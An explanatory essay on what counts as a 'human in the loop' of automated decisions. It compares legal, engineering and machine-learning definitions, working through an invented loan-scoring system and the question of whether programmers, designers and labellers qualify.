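# Whether programmers, designers and data labellers count as a human in the loop

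## Loops, development stages and the people involved

A "human in the loop" is a person whose contribution is part of an automated decision process, which runs from an input (a loan application, a radar signal) to an output (a refusal, a shot). Laws, military policies and company promises often require one, but they differ on who qualifies. A loan officer who reads an application and can reverse the computer's decision clearly qualifies. It is harder to say whether the programmers who wrote the software, the designers who decided what it should do and the workers who labelled its training data also qualify, because they all influenced the decision without seeing the application.

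Jones (2015) holds in *The Ironies of Automation Law* that "humans will always be in the loop" of automation, while Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most automated decision systems now in use have no loop for anybody to be in. Some of this disagreement is about the word "loop", which engineers use more strictly than lawyers or advertisers do.

### Open and closed loops

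In control engineering, a loop is a path that carries a machine's output back to whatever controls the machine. A heater on a timer has no such path. It runs from six to eight every morning however warm or cold the room is, and engineers call it an open-loop device because its controller does not measure the temperature it controls.

A thermostat closes the loop. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook, describes one on a day when it is 50°F outside and the setting rises to 65°F at six in the morning. A sensor reads the room temperature and the controller compares it with the setting. If the room is too cold, the gas valve opens. The valve shuts once the temperature is slightly above 65°F and opens again when it falls slightly below.

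The same chapter puts numbers on the difference, using a simplified cruise control for a car. Let r be the speed the driver wants in miles per hour, y the actual speed, u the throttle angle in degrees and w the slope of the road in per cent. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each per cent of slope takes away 5, so

y = 10u − 5w.

The open-loop controller sets u = r/10 and ignores the speedometer. The car then travels at r − 5w, which is exactly right on the flat. With the control set to 65, a slope of 1 per cent drags it down to 60. The closed-loop controller sets u = 10(r − y), so the throttle opens in proportion to the shortfall. Substituting that into the first equation gives

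101y = 100r − 5w,

and the same slope now costs 5/101 of a mile per hour, about 0.05 instead of 5. (There is a small price. On level ground the car settles at roughly 64.4 rather than 65, because this controller needs some shortfall to act on. Engineers usually cure that by setting the target slightly high.)

Somebody drove the car on a level road, found out how much speed each degree of throttle produced, and built that knowledge into the open-loop controller. The knowledge was correct, but it doesn't help on the hill because the controller receives no information about the hill.

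A person can be a working part of a closed loop. Engineers call it manual control when a driver watches the speedometer and moves the pedal, doing what the sensor and controller do in the automatic version. But having a person in the loop does not guarantee a good result. The textbook repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees and tried to do it by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

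In the engineer's diagram, the householder's choice of 65°F enters the loop from outside as an input, and no signal runs back to her. If she feels cold and turns the dial up, she closes a second, slower loop around the first. Much of the argument over programmers, designers and labellers depends on which of these loops the speaker means.

### Aviation, machine learning and weapons

The phrase "human in the loop" has at least three histories, the oldest in aviation. In *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA volume subtitled "Man in the Loop", Smith (1967) recalled that early aircraft were unstable without a pilot constantly correcting them. Autopilots later took over the balancing, and the pilot became more of a manager. Smith modelled the pilot as a component of the control system, with an equation that included a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and described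 two arrangements. In one, every steering command goes through the pilot. In the other, the vehicle can fly itself, and the pilot monitors it, interrupts it or takes command when he chooses.

That second position is close to what later writers call a human *on* the loop, a person outside the process who can stop, change or override its output. Smith required that the pilot have adequate information and adequate means to interrupt, and that he follow the flight throughout, because a person who takes over a moving system may need 15 to 30 seconds to adjust. Writers on aerospace still make much the same distinction. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reserves "in the loop" for systems that take no action until a human approves it.

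Simulation developed over the same period because engineers wanted to know how a pilot would cope with a vehicle before they built it. They put pilots in mock cockpits and had a computer supply the motion. Belsley (1963), in *Man-Machine System Simulation*, described expert pilots as the active human element in such experiments, almost as a measuring instrument. In the procedure that Smith recommended, test pilots fly each phase many times and grade the controls from 1 (excellent) to 10 (motions possibly violent enough to prevent escape). The engineers keep changing the instruments and the stability of the vehicle until the grades fall between 1 and 3. In this usage, a "human-in-the-loop" simulation is one that needs a person while it runs.

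The test pilot is in the loop of the simulation, second by second. He also influences every real flight that follows, because his grades helped to settle the design of the controls, but someone else will be flying. Whether he counts as in the loop depends on which process is meant, and the same is true of nearly everyone who builds a product before other people use it.

Machine-learning researchers applied the phrase "human in the loop" to the development of a system. Machine learning means fitting a computer model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) calls the labelling of those examples by human workers a simple form of human-in-the-loop machine learning. It also counts anyone who marks an email as spam, because the mark helps to improve the filter. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending in Germany, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025)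 report that computer scientists mostly place the human in development and training, while regulators place the human in the system's daily operation. They also trace the phrase to computer science. That is hard to accept given Smith's subtitle, and it seems more likely that machine-learning researchers took an older engineering expression and applied it to development.

In weapons policy, "human in the loop" refers to a person's role at the moment force is used. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used the term "human-in-the-loop" weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) explained that the term covers any system that requires a human command to select targets and deliver force, and gave the armed drones of that period as its example. The US Department of Defense preferred "semi-autonomous". Nobody in this discussion would have thought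 that a person who labelled photographs of tanks two years earlier was the human giving that command.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that these lineages have now converged in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction. An agent's user has to prevent harm as a pilot would and authorise serious actions as a weapons operator would, and the record of what she does may be used to train the next model. As a result, a company that employs labellers can truthfully advertise a human in the loop, in the machine-learning sense, to customers who understand the phrase in the weapons sense. Wilson and colleagues' title is their name for this kind of claim, by analogy with greenwashing.

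### From goal to complaint in an invented loan system

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and screens them with a machine-learning model.

Managers first decide what the system is for, such as giving quicker answers without more bad loans, and what will count as success. Designers then choose which questions go on the form, what the score represents, which scores lead to which result and what a loan officer sees on her screen. Programmers write the code that takes in the form, passes it to the model, compares the score with the limits and sends the letter.

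Meanwhile, other staff assemble the data. The lender collects 50,000 loan files, and 25 labellers mark them as sound or unsound, averaging 2,000 files each.

The lender's engineers then run supervised training, which means fitting a model to examples whose correct answers people have supplied. The model is a formula with many adjustable values. Training software feeds a file into the formula, gets back a score between 0 and 1, and compares the score with the labeller's mark, counting unsound as 1 and sound as 0. It then adjusts the values slightly so that the score would have been closer to the mark. It does this for all 50,000 files, usually several times. The engineers choose the type of formula, start the run and decide when to stop it. The values do not change after that.

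Testers try the finished model on files not used in training and count its mistakes. If there are too many, the work goes back a stage or two. Otherwise a manager approves the release. Everything up to this point is design time, when people specify, code, train and test a system. Run time follows, when the system is in use and producing outputs.

At run time an applicant types in her details and the model returns a score, which estimates the chance that her application is unsound. The software then sorts the month's applications like this:

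| Score | Applications a month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | 7,200 | Approved, with no person looking |
| 0.18 to 0.22 | 500 | A loan officer reads the file and decides |
| Above 0.22 | 2,300 | Refused, with no person looking |

So people decide 500 cases and the software decides the other 9,500. Each month, analysts check how many applications the system approves and how many borrowers fall behind on repayments, and they can ask for a new limit or a retrained model. Finally, a member of staff reads complaints from refused applicants and may reopen their files.

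Real lenders can be less automatic than this. Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, ten of them employees of German lending institutions, about consumer loans of up to roughly a million euros. The banks' systems showed a green, yellow or red light, and interviewees said the systems used fixed rules and no machine learning. Management set the rules and IT staff put them into the software. A yellow light sent the application to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently of the system. Even a red light was a recommendation, and in special circumstances staff could depart from it or bypass the system.

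One adviser described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily cover the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income, and it took a person to see that the loan was reasonable. In the invented system, an application like his could come out above 0.22, in which case nobody would read it.

Züger and colleagues also found that no single loop could include everyone involved. They describe several intertwined loops for building the scoring system, producing an outside credit score and handling the application. They include the applicant too, because an online form makes her responsible for entering the facts correctly.

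The invented lender has several loops too, and not all of them are closed. Training is a closed loop in the engineer's sense because the model's error is used to adjust the model, and the labellers' marks play the same role as the temperature in a thermostat. Wilson and colleagues accept that this kind of learning can be a real loop when people give the feedback, but add that such loops are not designed to provide oversight, which means watching a system with the knowledge, authority and means to correct it. Their complaint is about the finished product, which takes in information and produces a decision without needing any feedback.

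For this lender they are mostly right, though monitoring complicates this. The analysts eventually learn whether approved borrowers repay or default. A refused applicant can do neither, so no amount of monitoring data will directly show that a particular refusal was a mistake. Monitoring therefore closes the loop for the 7,200 approved applicants but not for the 2,300 refused ones, unless one of them complains.

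Suppose an applicant scores 0.23, meaning that the model estimates a 23 per cent chance that her application is unsound. By that estimate, it is much more likely to be sound. A loan officer would have read the application if it had scored 0.22, but at 0.23 the software refuses her within seconds, and no employee of the lender knows that she applied. Yet managers set the goal behind that refusal, designers set the limit at 0.22, programmers wrote the line that compares her score with it, and 25 labellers supplied the judgements used to train the model to recognise unsound applications. Was any human in the loop of her refusal?

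## Competing definitions of a human in the loop

Whether any human was in the loop of that refusal depends on the definition. Legal scholars who study single decisions would say no, while a machine-learning researcher might count the labellers and say yes. An EU expert group's terms can include people who work on the design, but as humans "on" the loop rather than in it. These writers defined the term for different purposes, which explains much of their disagreement.

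A second applicant helps to separate the definitions. She scores 0.20, so a loan officer reads her file and decides.

### Taking part in a single decision

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as an individual "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". The definition suits the paper's survey of existing law, since lawmakers tend to think about such an individual because she is concrete and easy to identify.

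The definition is broad enough to include a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic program on a patient and a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search halfway through. Crootof and colleagues also include people whom other writers would place on the loop. For contrast, they describe a company whose software scans job applicants' CVs and video interviews and rejects anyone who doesn't meet its criteria. If nobody reviews any of this, humans are off the loop. If somebody can change or approve an individual result, a human is in the loop. The loan applicant at 0.23 is in the same position as the rejected job applicants.

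Under Crootof and colleagues' definition, a person can be in the loop without being good at the job. The loan officer is still in the loop if she has thirty seconds for each file and, without reading it, refuses everyone above 0.20 and approves the rest. Crootof and colleagues wanted to include such people because laws often put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what the law expects of them, and a narrower definition would have hidden that problem.

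They also call their own definition misleading. Looking only at one decision leaves out the people who designed the system and chose its training data, and a regulator may overlook the organisations behind it. The definition describes how lawmakers tend to think, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the paper's own view that programmers don't matter.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use a stricter definition. A machine does the first sorting of cases, and a person has "some degree of meaningful influence" over what happens in particular ones. The person does not need a veto. It can be enough to move a case up the queue or decide which cases deserve more of the staff's time. But the person must have real discretion, and the thirty-second loan officer, who uses none, is at best a doubtful case. If the lender had ordered her to follow the score, she would clearly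 not count.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues explicitly exclude upstream involvement, listing coding, product design and supervised learning. They accept that this work matters and that people shape every technical system, but they were studying what happens to the specific person a decision affects, and they found it hard to make useful distinctions once everybody counted. Both groups of scholars leave the programmer out because they were studying something else, not because they think she lacks influence.

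### Actual and apparent involvement

The main purpose of *Strange Loops* is to distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether a human appears to be, two questions that people usually treat as one. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues name the four possible combinations of answers. The loan examples here are invented.

| | A person has meaningful influence | No person has meaningful influence |
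|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a loan officer decides at 0.20 and telephones the applicant to explain | Skeuomorphic humanity: the software refuses at 0.23, and the letter carries an officer's printed signature |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation: a loan officer decides at 0.20, but the applicant sees only an automatic message | Full automation: the software refuses at 0.23, and the website tells the applicant so |

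Designers call a feature "skeuomorphic" when it imitates an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. A person can be ornamental in the same way. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns a driver away because the driver's insurance card is on her phone and not on paper. The driver may think a good enough argument will change the clerk's mind, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

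In faux automation, a machine seems to work by itself while people direct it. A delivery robot on the Berkeley campus looked as if it steered itself, but workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds.

Another of their examples doesn't fit their definition well. Amazon's technicians listened to recordings of customers talking to its voice assistant, Alexa, to improve the software. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count this as faux automation, which by definition has a human in the loop. Yet the technicians could not change an answer that a customer had already heard, so their work looks much more like supervised training, which the definition excludes. The technicians were in the loop that improved Alexa but not in the loop that produced its replies, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues seem to confuse the two.

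Someone misled into believing that a person handled her case may think she has more chances to get the outcome changed than she does. For example, the applicant with the signed letter might spend an evening writing to an officer who has never seen her file.

### Definitions that reach back to design and training

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the European Commission, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which distinguishes three forms of human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that a human can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that a human can oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and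 how to use it.

The expert group took the monitoring role familiar from aviation and added the design cycle to it. The group was writing for organisations that build and use AI, and the European Commission describes the checklist that followed in July 2020 as a self-assessment tool for developers and deployers. The group may have included the design cycle because these readers needed terms that covered their own work.

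The wording joins design and monitoring with "and", which leaves unclear whether the same people must do both. If they must, a programmer who moves to another project on release day is not on the loop. If either is enough, almost everybody who worked on the design is. It is also unclear whether doing the design counts as *intervening* in it. The word fits a reviewer who can send a design back better than the person who drew it up.

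The Guidelines' definition of human-in-the-loop has a different problem, because it applies to a whole system and requires that a human be able to intervene in every cycle. At the invented lender, a person decides only one application in twenty, so by this definition the system has no human in the loop, even though a human decides the case at 0.20.

Machine-learning researchers use the phrase "in the loop" for people who work before release. The clearest case is active learning, in which the training software selects the examples that a person marks. Suppose the lender had marked only some of its files. Its engineers train a model on those and run it on the rest. The software then sends a labeller the files that score close to 0.5, where the model is least able to tell sound from unsound. She marks them, and the engineers train the model again with her marks included. The cycle then repeats,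 but it can't continue unless she keeps marking files.

The 25 labellers in the invented system simply marked every file before training began, with no software choosing files for them. *Society-in-the-Loop* also counts this kind of labelling as having a human in the loop. In both versions, the aim is a more accurate model. Züger and colleagues object that a definition confined to development cannot describe how people and software work together once a lender is using the system. They also object to the usual regulatory definition, which leaves out development.

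Their own proposed definition counts anyone whose role or interaction, at any stage of a system's life, significantly affects the quality of decisions. To judge significance, they suggest looking at how close a contribution is to the decision and how much power the person had to influence it.

Those two considerations can lead to different answers. The designer who set the limit at 0.22 had a large effect on the applicant at 0.23, because if she had chosen 0.24 a loan officer would have read the file. But she made her choice long before the application arrived, and she had no say over it when it did. One labeller supplied about 4 per cent of the marks, and nobody could easily say what difference those marks made to a single score. Züger and colleagues admit that people will argue about what counts as significant, and they think the argument is useful. It probably is for researchers who want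 to find everyone who affects a bank's decisions, but it would be less useful to a lender that needs to know soon whether it complies with a rule.

### Constitutive and corrective involvement

Baum and Laux (2026) attribute much of the confusion to the image of standing "in" or "on" a loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, they ask what would happen without the person.

Under one definition, a person H is in the loop of a decision process P if and only if P cannot effectively produce a decision by any route without H's contribution. This makes H's involvement constitutive. H is on the loop, a corrective form of involvement, if and only if P produces a decision by default, meaning when nobody outside P intervenes, and H could either intervene to prevent, change or override that decision or change P itself.

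Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, where the human is a gate, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, where the human is a switch, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Baum and Laux see the move from level 5 to level 6 as a change in kind, although on the scale it is just one more small step towards automation.

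The lender could make the same change without altering anything on the loan officer's screen. At present, the application at 0.20 waits until she decides. The software could instead approve it after 48 hours unless she objected. She might read the same files with the same care, but when she went on holiday, the software would approve the applications instead of letting them pile up.

How well a person does the work doesn't affect the classification. A compulsory signature is a gate even if it has become routine. A person who watches a process that can run without her, and doesn't intervene, makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux don't regard her as idle, because she would have intervened if the output had been faulty.

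Baum and Laux exclude the programmer from the loop, though she might seem to pass this test because there would be no decision without her code either. They consider only run time, and they treat the person's contribution as an event in the chain that leads to the output. The code was already in place when the applicant typed in her details, and the software doesn't wait for the programmer at any point. The result depends on where the process begins, which the definition alone doesn't settle.

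The definition has a smaller difficulty when several people share a job. If one loan officer is ill and a colleague takes the file, no particular officer was necessary. Similarly, if one of the 25 labellers had never turned up, training would have gone ahead on about 48,000 files. The definition works better if H stands for a role that somebody has to fill, such as loan officer or labeller.

Corrective involvement can come after an output has already reached its user. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. An AI learning assistant answered questions from 159 students, and each tutor later read the conversation logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Faas and colleagues place the tutors on the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, because their feedback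 could change how the assistant behaved later. In practice, the lecturer used the feedback to update the model only once, and the tutors never became confident that their interventions mattered.

Baum and Laux also claim that oversight is a corrective role. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. When the loan officer decides the case at 0.20, she is doing part of the lender's work, and that alone doesn't make her an overseer of the model. If she notices that the model keeps giving high scores to people who have just taken a severance payment, and she has the training and authority to have it corrected, she is overseeing it. The same person can do both, although Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process may lose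 her critical distance from it.

The claim fits some uses of the word "oversight" better than others. Crootof and colleagues cite a rule in the oversight article of the draft EU AI Act of 2021 under which two people had to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acted on them. Those two people are gates, and most readers would say they also oversee the system. Baum and Laux can reply that the two people hold both roles at once. That reply is consistent, but then nobody can tell from "gate" or "switch" alone whether a person is providing oversight.

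Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort the same arrangements by what the software does with a person's answer. They borrow a model from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. In this model a program can pause, send a question to an outside source, in this case a human, and carry on with the answer. A question is a *real query* if different answers can send the program down different paths, and those paths don't all have the same set of possible outputs.

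If the program makes no real query and the person can only let it run or stop it, they call the arrangement trivial monitoring. If it makes exactly one real query and then halts, with the person's answer as its output, they call it endpoint action. If it makes more than one, with no fixed limit, they call it involved interaction. In their example, a car's route planner might show the driver one route to accept or reject, show her several to choose from, or plan the journey with her, from when to leave to where to stop.

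Part of the difference is practical. A program could in theory replace a fixed series of questions with a single choice from a long list, but twenty yes-or-no questions would need a list of more than a million (2²⁰) options, which no driver could use.

The applicant who scores 0.20 gets endpoint action. The model produces the score, the software passes the file to the officer, and her answer is the result. At 0.23, the software doesn't refer the file to anyone. Chiodo and colleagues state that they don't cover human input during training or development, so they have no category for the programmer or the labeller.

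Baum and Laux can disagree with Chiodo and colleagues about the same person. An officer might have to approve each refusal, with her only alternative being to stop it and leave the application undecided. Baum and Laux would call her a gate, and so in the loop, because no refusal takes effect without her. Chiodo and colleagues would call her work trivial monitoring, which they associate with being on the loop, because she cannot change *what* the software decides. Baum and Laux are asking whether the process can finish without her, while Chiodo and colleagues are asking whether she can affect the content of the result, which is what a refused applicant would care about.

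Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly because each real query gives the human some idea of what the machine is doing. They add that it can be hard to show that the machine uses the human's answers. A real query also doesn't guarantee a thoughtful reply, since the loan officer who spends thirty seconds on each file receives a real query every time.

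### The loan system under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to six people at the invented lender. The monitoring engineer is one of the analysts who check the results each month. "Out for both" means the person is neither in nor on the loop for either the applicant at 0.23 or the one at 0.20. The machine-learning column covers the training loop, so its entries are the same for both applicants.

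| Person | Crootof and colleagues | Brennan-Marquez and colleagues | EU expert group | Machine-learning usage | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Out for both | Out for both | On the loop for both, if design work is enough | Usually out | Out for both |
| Designer | Out for both | Out for both | On the loop for both, if design work is enough | Usually out | Out for both, unless she keeps revising the limits |
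| Labeller | Out for both | Out for both | Doubtful: she supplies data and may have no say in the design | In | Out for both |
| Tester | Out for both | Out for both | On the loop for both, if she can send the design back | In, on a broad reading | Out for both |
| Loan officer | Out at 0.23, in at 0.20 | Out at 0.23, in at 0.20 if she uses real discretion | Can intervene at 0.20 only, so not in every cycle | Out, unless the lender trains on her decisions | Out at 0.23, in at 0.20 |
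| Monitoring engineer | Out for both | Out for both | On the loop for both | In, if her findings lead to retraining | On the loop of the lending process, but unable to change either result |

The applicant who scored 0.23 has no human in the loop under any definition that concerns her own case. The people in the machine-learning column count as in the loop because they worked on the model, and they would count even if she had never applied.

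Under Baum and Laux's definition, a designer counts as a human in the loop if she can correct a live process through limits that she sets in advance and can revise. The monitoring engineer's status is also uncertain, because the analysts can only request changes. If somebody else has to approve those requests, that person controls whether the process changes.

### Naming the process

Several of these disagreements disappear when each side names the process it means. A labeller who marks the files that a lending model cannot classify reliably is in the loop for training, which stops without her, but not for lending, where the software scores applications whether or not she still works there.

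Baum and Laux define their terms relative to P, so the same person can have different roles in different tasks of one system. In their example, a self-driving car may need its driver to confirm a change of lane, which puts her in the loop of lane changes. It may choose its own route unless she overrides it, which puts her on the loop of routing. When it brakes in an emergency, it acts too fast for her to do anything. Crootof and colleagues similarly say that whether an elevator has a human in the loop depends on whether choosing the floor is part of the task.

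At the lender, the manager who approves the release is a gate in the release process, because the model doesn't go into use without her approval. The programmers are in the loop of producing the software. These roles don't put the manager or the programmers in the process that starts when an applicant submits a form.

Where a description of the process ends also affects who counts as part of it, even when the lender does nothing differently. If the description ends when the refusal letter goes out, the member of staff who reads complaints comes too late to be part of the process. If it includes complaints, she is a human on the loop, because she can reopen the file at 0.23 and reverse the refusal.

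A lender could therefore describe a process that runs from the managers' first meeting to the refusal letter, which would include everyone who worked on the system. Baum and Laux's wording does not rule this out, except that they chose to write about run time. The purpose of the requirement can rule it out. If the aim is a more accurate model, the relevant process is training. If the aim is for somebody to notice a sound applicant whom the model has scored badly, the process has to be the handling of her application, because nobody could have noticed the bad score before she applied.

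The choice would also affect the lender's wage bill. If a rule required a human in the loop of every refusal, the lender would have to find people to read another 2,300 files a month. If it required only "a human in the loop", the lender could cite its 25 labellers and hire nobody.

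## The argument that people are present at every stage

A lender that cited its 25 labellers to satisfy a rule would need a reason to think that labelling counts. One general argument seems to provide it, and the argument covers programmers and designers too:

1. Every automated system depends on people at each stage of its life.
2. The choices those people make shape each output.
3. Anyone who shapes an output takes part in the decision.
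4. So there is always a human in the loop.

Scholars have mostly offered evidence for the first two steps. The evidence is good, but the argument depends just as much on the third step, which treats influence as a kind of participation.

### How people shape automated systems

Crootof and colleagues called their own narrow definition misleading because it leaves out so many people. Besides designing a system and selecting its training data, people choose the question it answers, act on the answer and evaluate the results. They write, "It's humans all the way down." For a self-driving truck, they list the engineers who set the software's tolerance for risk, the insurance agents who judge it safer than a human driver, and the employers who order their drivers to use it. They also list the city officials who decide where the bike lanes go, and former truck drivers who have formed a union or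 left for a better employer.

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) describes people as "instrumental in every step used to create AI", including some steps far from the model itself. If developers neglect the security of an AI system that controls the locks releasing water into a river, criminals could disable it and demand a ransom while the water backs up and floods the land upstream. Developers can also train a sound model on too little data, or test it in conditions unlike those in which people will use it.

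Jones emphasises that machines fail and need people to repair them, and that designers build their own limitations into even the most autonomous systems. One of her examples, taken from the legal scholar Danielle Citron, is a public benefits system in Colorado that required staff to record whether an applicant was a "beggar". Whoever put that question into the software influenced how officials treated applicants years later.

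The anthropologist Nick Seaver came to a similar view through fieldwork with engineers who build music recommender systems. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018), he advises anyone who cannot see a human in the loop to look for a bigger loop. This is good advice for an anthropologist studying where engineers' tastes and guesses enter a product. It is less useful as a test of whether a system has a human in the loop, because the loop can always be widened until it includes a person.

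The first step of the argument is therefore fairly secure. AI-written code and AI feedback that replaces human labels weaken it somewhat, but people still decide to build and use such systems.

The second step is true of the people as a group, but less clearly true of each person. At the hypothetical lender, the programmer who wrote the code that sends out letters affected how the applicant who scored 0.23 learned of her refusal, but not whether the software refused her. Any one labeller may also have had no effect on the refusal, and it would be odd to say that he shaped her score merely because he belonged to a group that did.

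### Moving the elevator and choosing the floor

Writers on automation often cite the elevator as a machine that no longer needs a human in the loop. Early elevators had operators, partly to reassure a nervous public. Jones thinks a human is still in the loop. She divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The passenger does the first three by working out where she needs to go and pressing a button, and only the fourth is automatic.

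Crootof and colleagues use the same example to show that the answer depends on how a regulator describes the task. If the task is to move the car to the requested floor, there has been no human in the loop since the operators left. If the task includes deciding when to call the elevator and which floor to visit, every passenger is a human in the loop. A law that required a human in the loop of "elevator operation" might therefore change nothing, or might force building owners to hire operators again.

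The example gives less support than it first appears to for counting programmers and designers as humans in the loop. Describing the task more broadly puts the passenger in the loop, but the engineer who designed the control panel is outside it on either description.

Whether anyone is in the loop for the loan also depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to assess an application, nobody is in the loop at 0.23. If the task is to seek a loan, the first person to join the loop is the applicant, who decided to apply and typed in her details. But she doesn't choose the result the way an elevator passenger chooses a floor. In terms of Jones's four stages, she supplies information, and the software analyses it, selects the refusal and carries it out.

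### Two conclusions from the same evidence

The evidence that people shape automated systems could support two different conclusions. One is that regulators should govern upstream people, whose work comes before the particular decision, as well as the person at the end. The other is that upstream people already satisfy a demand for human oversight. A legislator who accepted the first conclusion would write more rules for the lender, but the lender could use the second to argue that it already complied.

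Jones argues for better governance of design and use. She examines five cases in which lawmakers or judges responded to automation by adding or removing a human, and finds that each response failed to protect the intended value or made matters worse. In 1893 Congress required American railroads to fit automatic couplers to freight cars, because joining the cars was injuring workers. In 1894, one railroad employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railroads complied, the rates rose to one in 357 and one in 19.

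Jones blames lawmakers for ignoring how workers dealt with the cars and with one another. The figures alone can't prove that, since traffic or the reporting of accidents may also have changed. She argues more broadly that safety improved after the railroads adopted broader programmes, including inspections and accident reports, and that employee injuries and deaths fell by 75 per cent between 1920 and 1940. She proposes seven principles for designing and using automation, including assessing risks, testing for discrimination and comparing different ways to divide the work between people and machines.

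Jones doesn't think that the people who build a system satisfy every demand for a human in the loop. She describes a 1995 European directive as giving people a right to a human in the loop of decisions that significantly affect them. If the builders were enough, Europeans would already have had a human in the loop of every such decision before the directive was drafted. Jones seems to use the phrase in two senses, a broad one when she writes that humans will always be in the loop and a narrower one when she describes this law.

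The wording Crootof and colleagues use comes closer to the other conclusion. They call each person on the self-driving truck list a human in the loop of "a complex sociotechnical system", meaning the machine together with the people and organisations around it. But in the same sentence they call each of those people a potential target for regulators. They worry that a lawmaker who notices only the person at the last step will regulate only her, although she can do no more than her skills, her resources and the system allow. The lawmaker would then appear to have acted, while the organisations that designed and deployed the system would carry on as before. Crootof and colleagues also still classify hiring software that nobody reviews as having humans *off* the loop, although people wrote it.

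Tschider, as her title suggests, places developers outside the loop. She reserves "in the loop" for people involved while a decision is being made, which includes someone supervising an AI-controlled nuclear reactor but not someone reviewing a website's moderation decisions afterwards. One of her examples closely resembles the invented lender. A person applies for a car loan on a website, an AI system decides, and nobody can review the decision. Tschider lists the human effort in that loop as "None", although she finds in the same article that people are instrumental in every step of making AI.

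Timing is also central to Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), an article on whether people should have a right to a decision by a person. Huq argues that human and machine decisions are harder to tell apart than they look once one examines how engineers design and use machine learning. He concludes that claims to a human decision turn on "the timing, and not the sheer fact" of human involvement. In effect, he accepts most of the evidence about upstream people but denies that it settles the matter. If a person has influenced both kinds of decision, someone who asks for a human decision must be asking for a person to be involved at a particular point.

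A case that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil shows why this matters. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. People had built the check and chosen its sources, but their involvement did not prevent the mistake. No one found it until one person looked into her result.

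Huq nevertheless doubts that there is a general case for a right to a human decision. He considers accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to others, and finds that none of them justifies a general right. He suggests that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would usually deal better with unfairness, invasions of privacy and discrimination. Someone who thinks careful upstream work is enough could follow him and argue that requiring a human is a bad rule, which would be more straightforward than claiming that the lender has already obeyed it.

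None of the four works uses these arguments to conclude that programmers, designers or labellers already satisfy a demand for oversight. The EU expert group came closer to this conclusion when it described people who can intervene in the design cycle as "on the loop", and some states count control at earlier stages towards human control over the use of weapons. But intervening in a design or controlling it involves much more than contributing to it.

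### Whether influence is participation

Someone could still defend the conclusion these writers avoid, but it depends on the third step of the argument, that anyone who shapes an output takes part in the decision. There are two objections to that step.

One objection is that this argument makes the test trivial. If influence is enough, every system has a human in the loop, even a heater on a timer, because somebody set the timer. A rule requiring a human in the loop would then forbid nothing, and a lender could dismiss its loan officers and still comply.

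Counting programmers as humans in the loop would also make parts of existing law meaningless. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a programmer takes part in every decision her code produces, no decision is solely automated, and nobody could ever use this right. Lawyers generally avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect.

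A defender might accept this and say that the law should stop talking about full automation because it is a myth. This has some merit, because words like "autonomous" can obscure a great deal of human labour. But somebody read the file of the applicant at 0.20 and nobody read the file of the applicant at 0.23, and people would still need a way to express that difference. If lawmakers replaced "human in the loop" with "human who considered the case", a lender could claim that its designers had considered every case in advance, which would restart the same dispute.

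The other objection is that someone can be a remote cause of a decision without taking part in it. Suppose the loan officer had a bookkeeping teacher who taught her to distrust irregular income, and she refuses the applicant at 0.20 for that reason. The teacher influenced the refusal, perhaps decisively, but he took no part in it and may have died years ago.

The comparison is imperfect because a programmer has much tighter control over the result than a teacher has over a pupil. The software applies the limit of 0.22 exactly as the programmer wrote it, whereas an officer can decide that her teacher was wrong.

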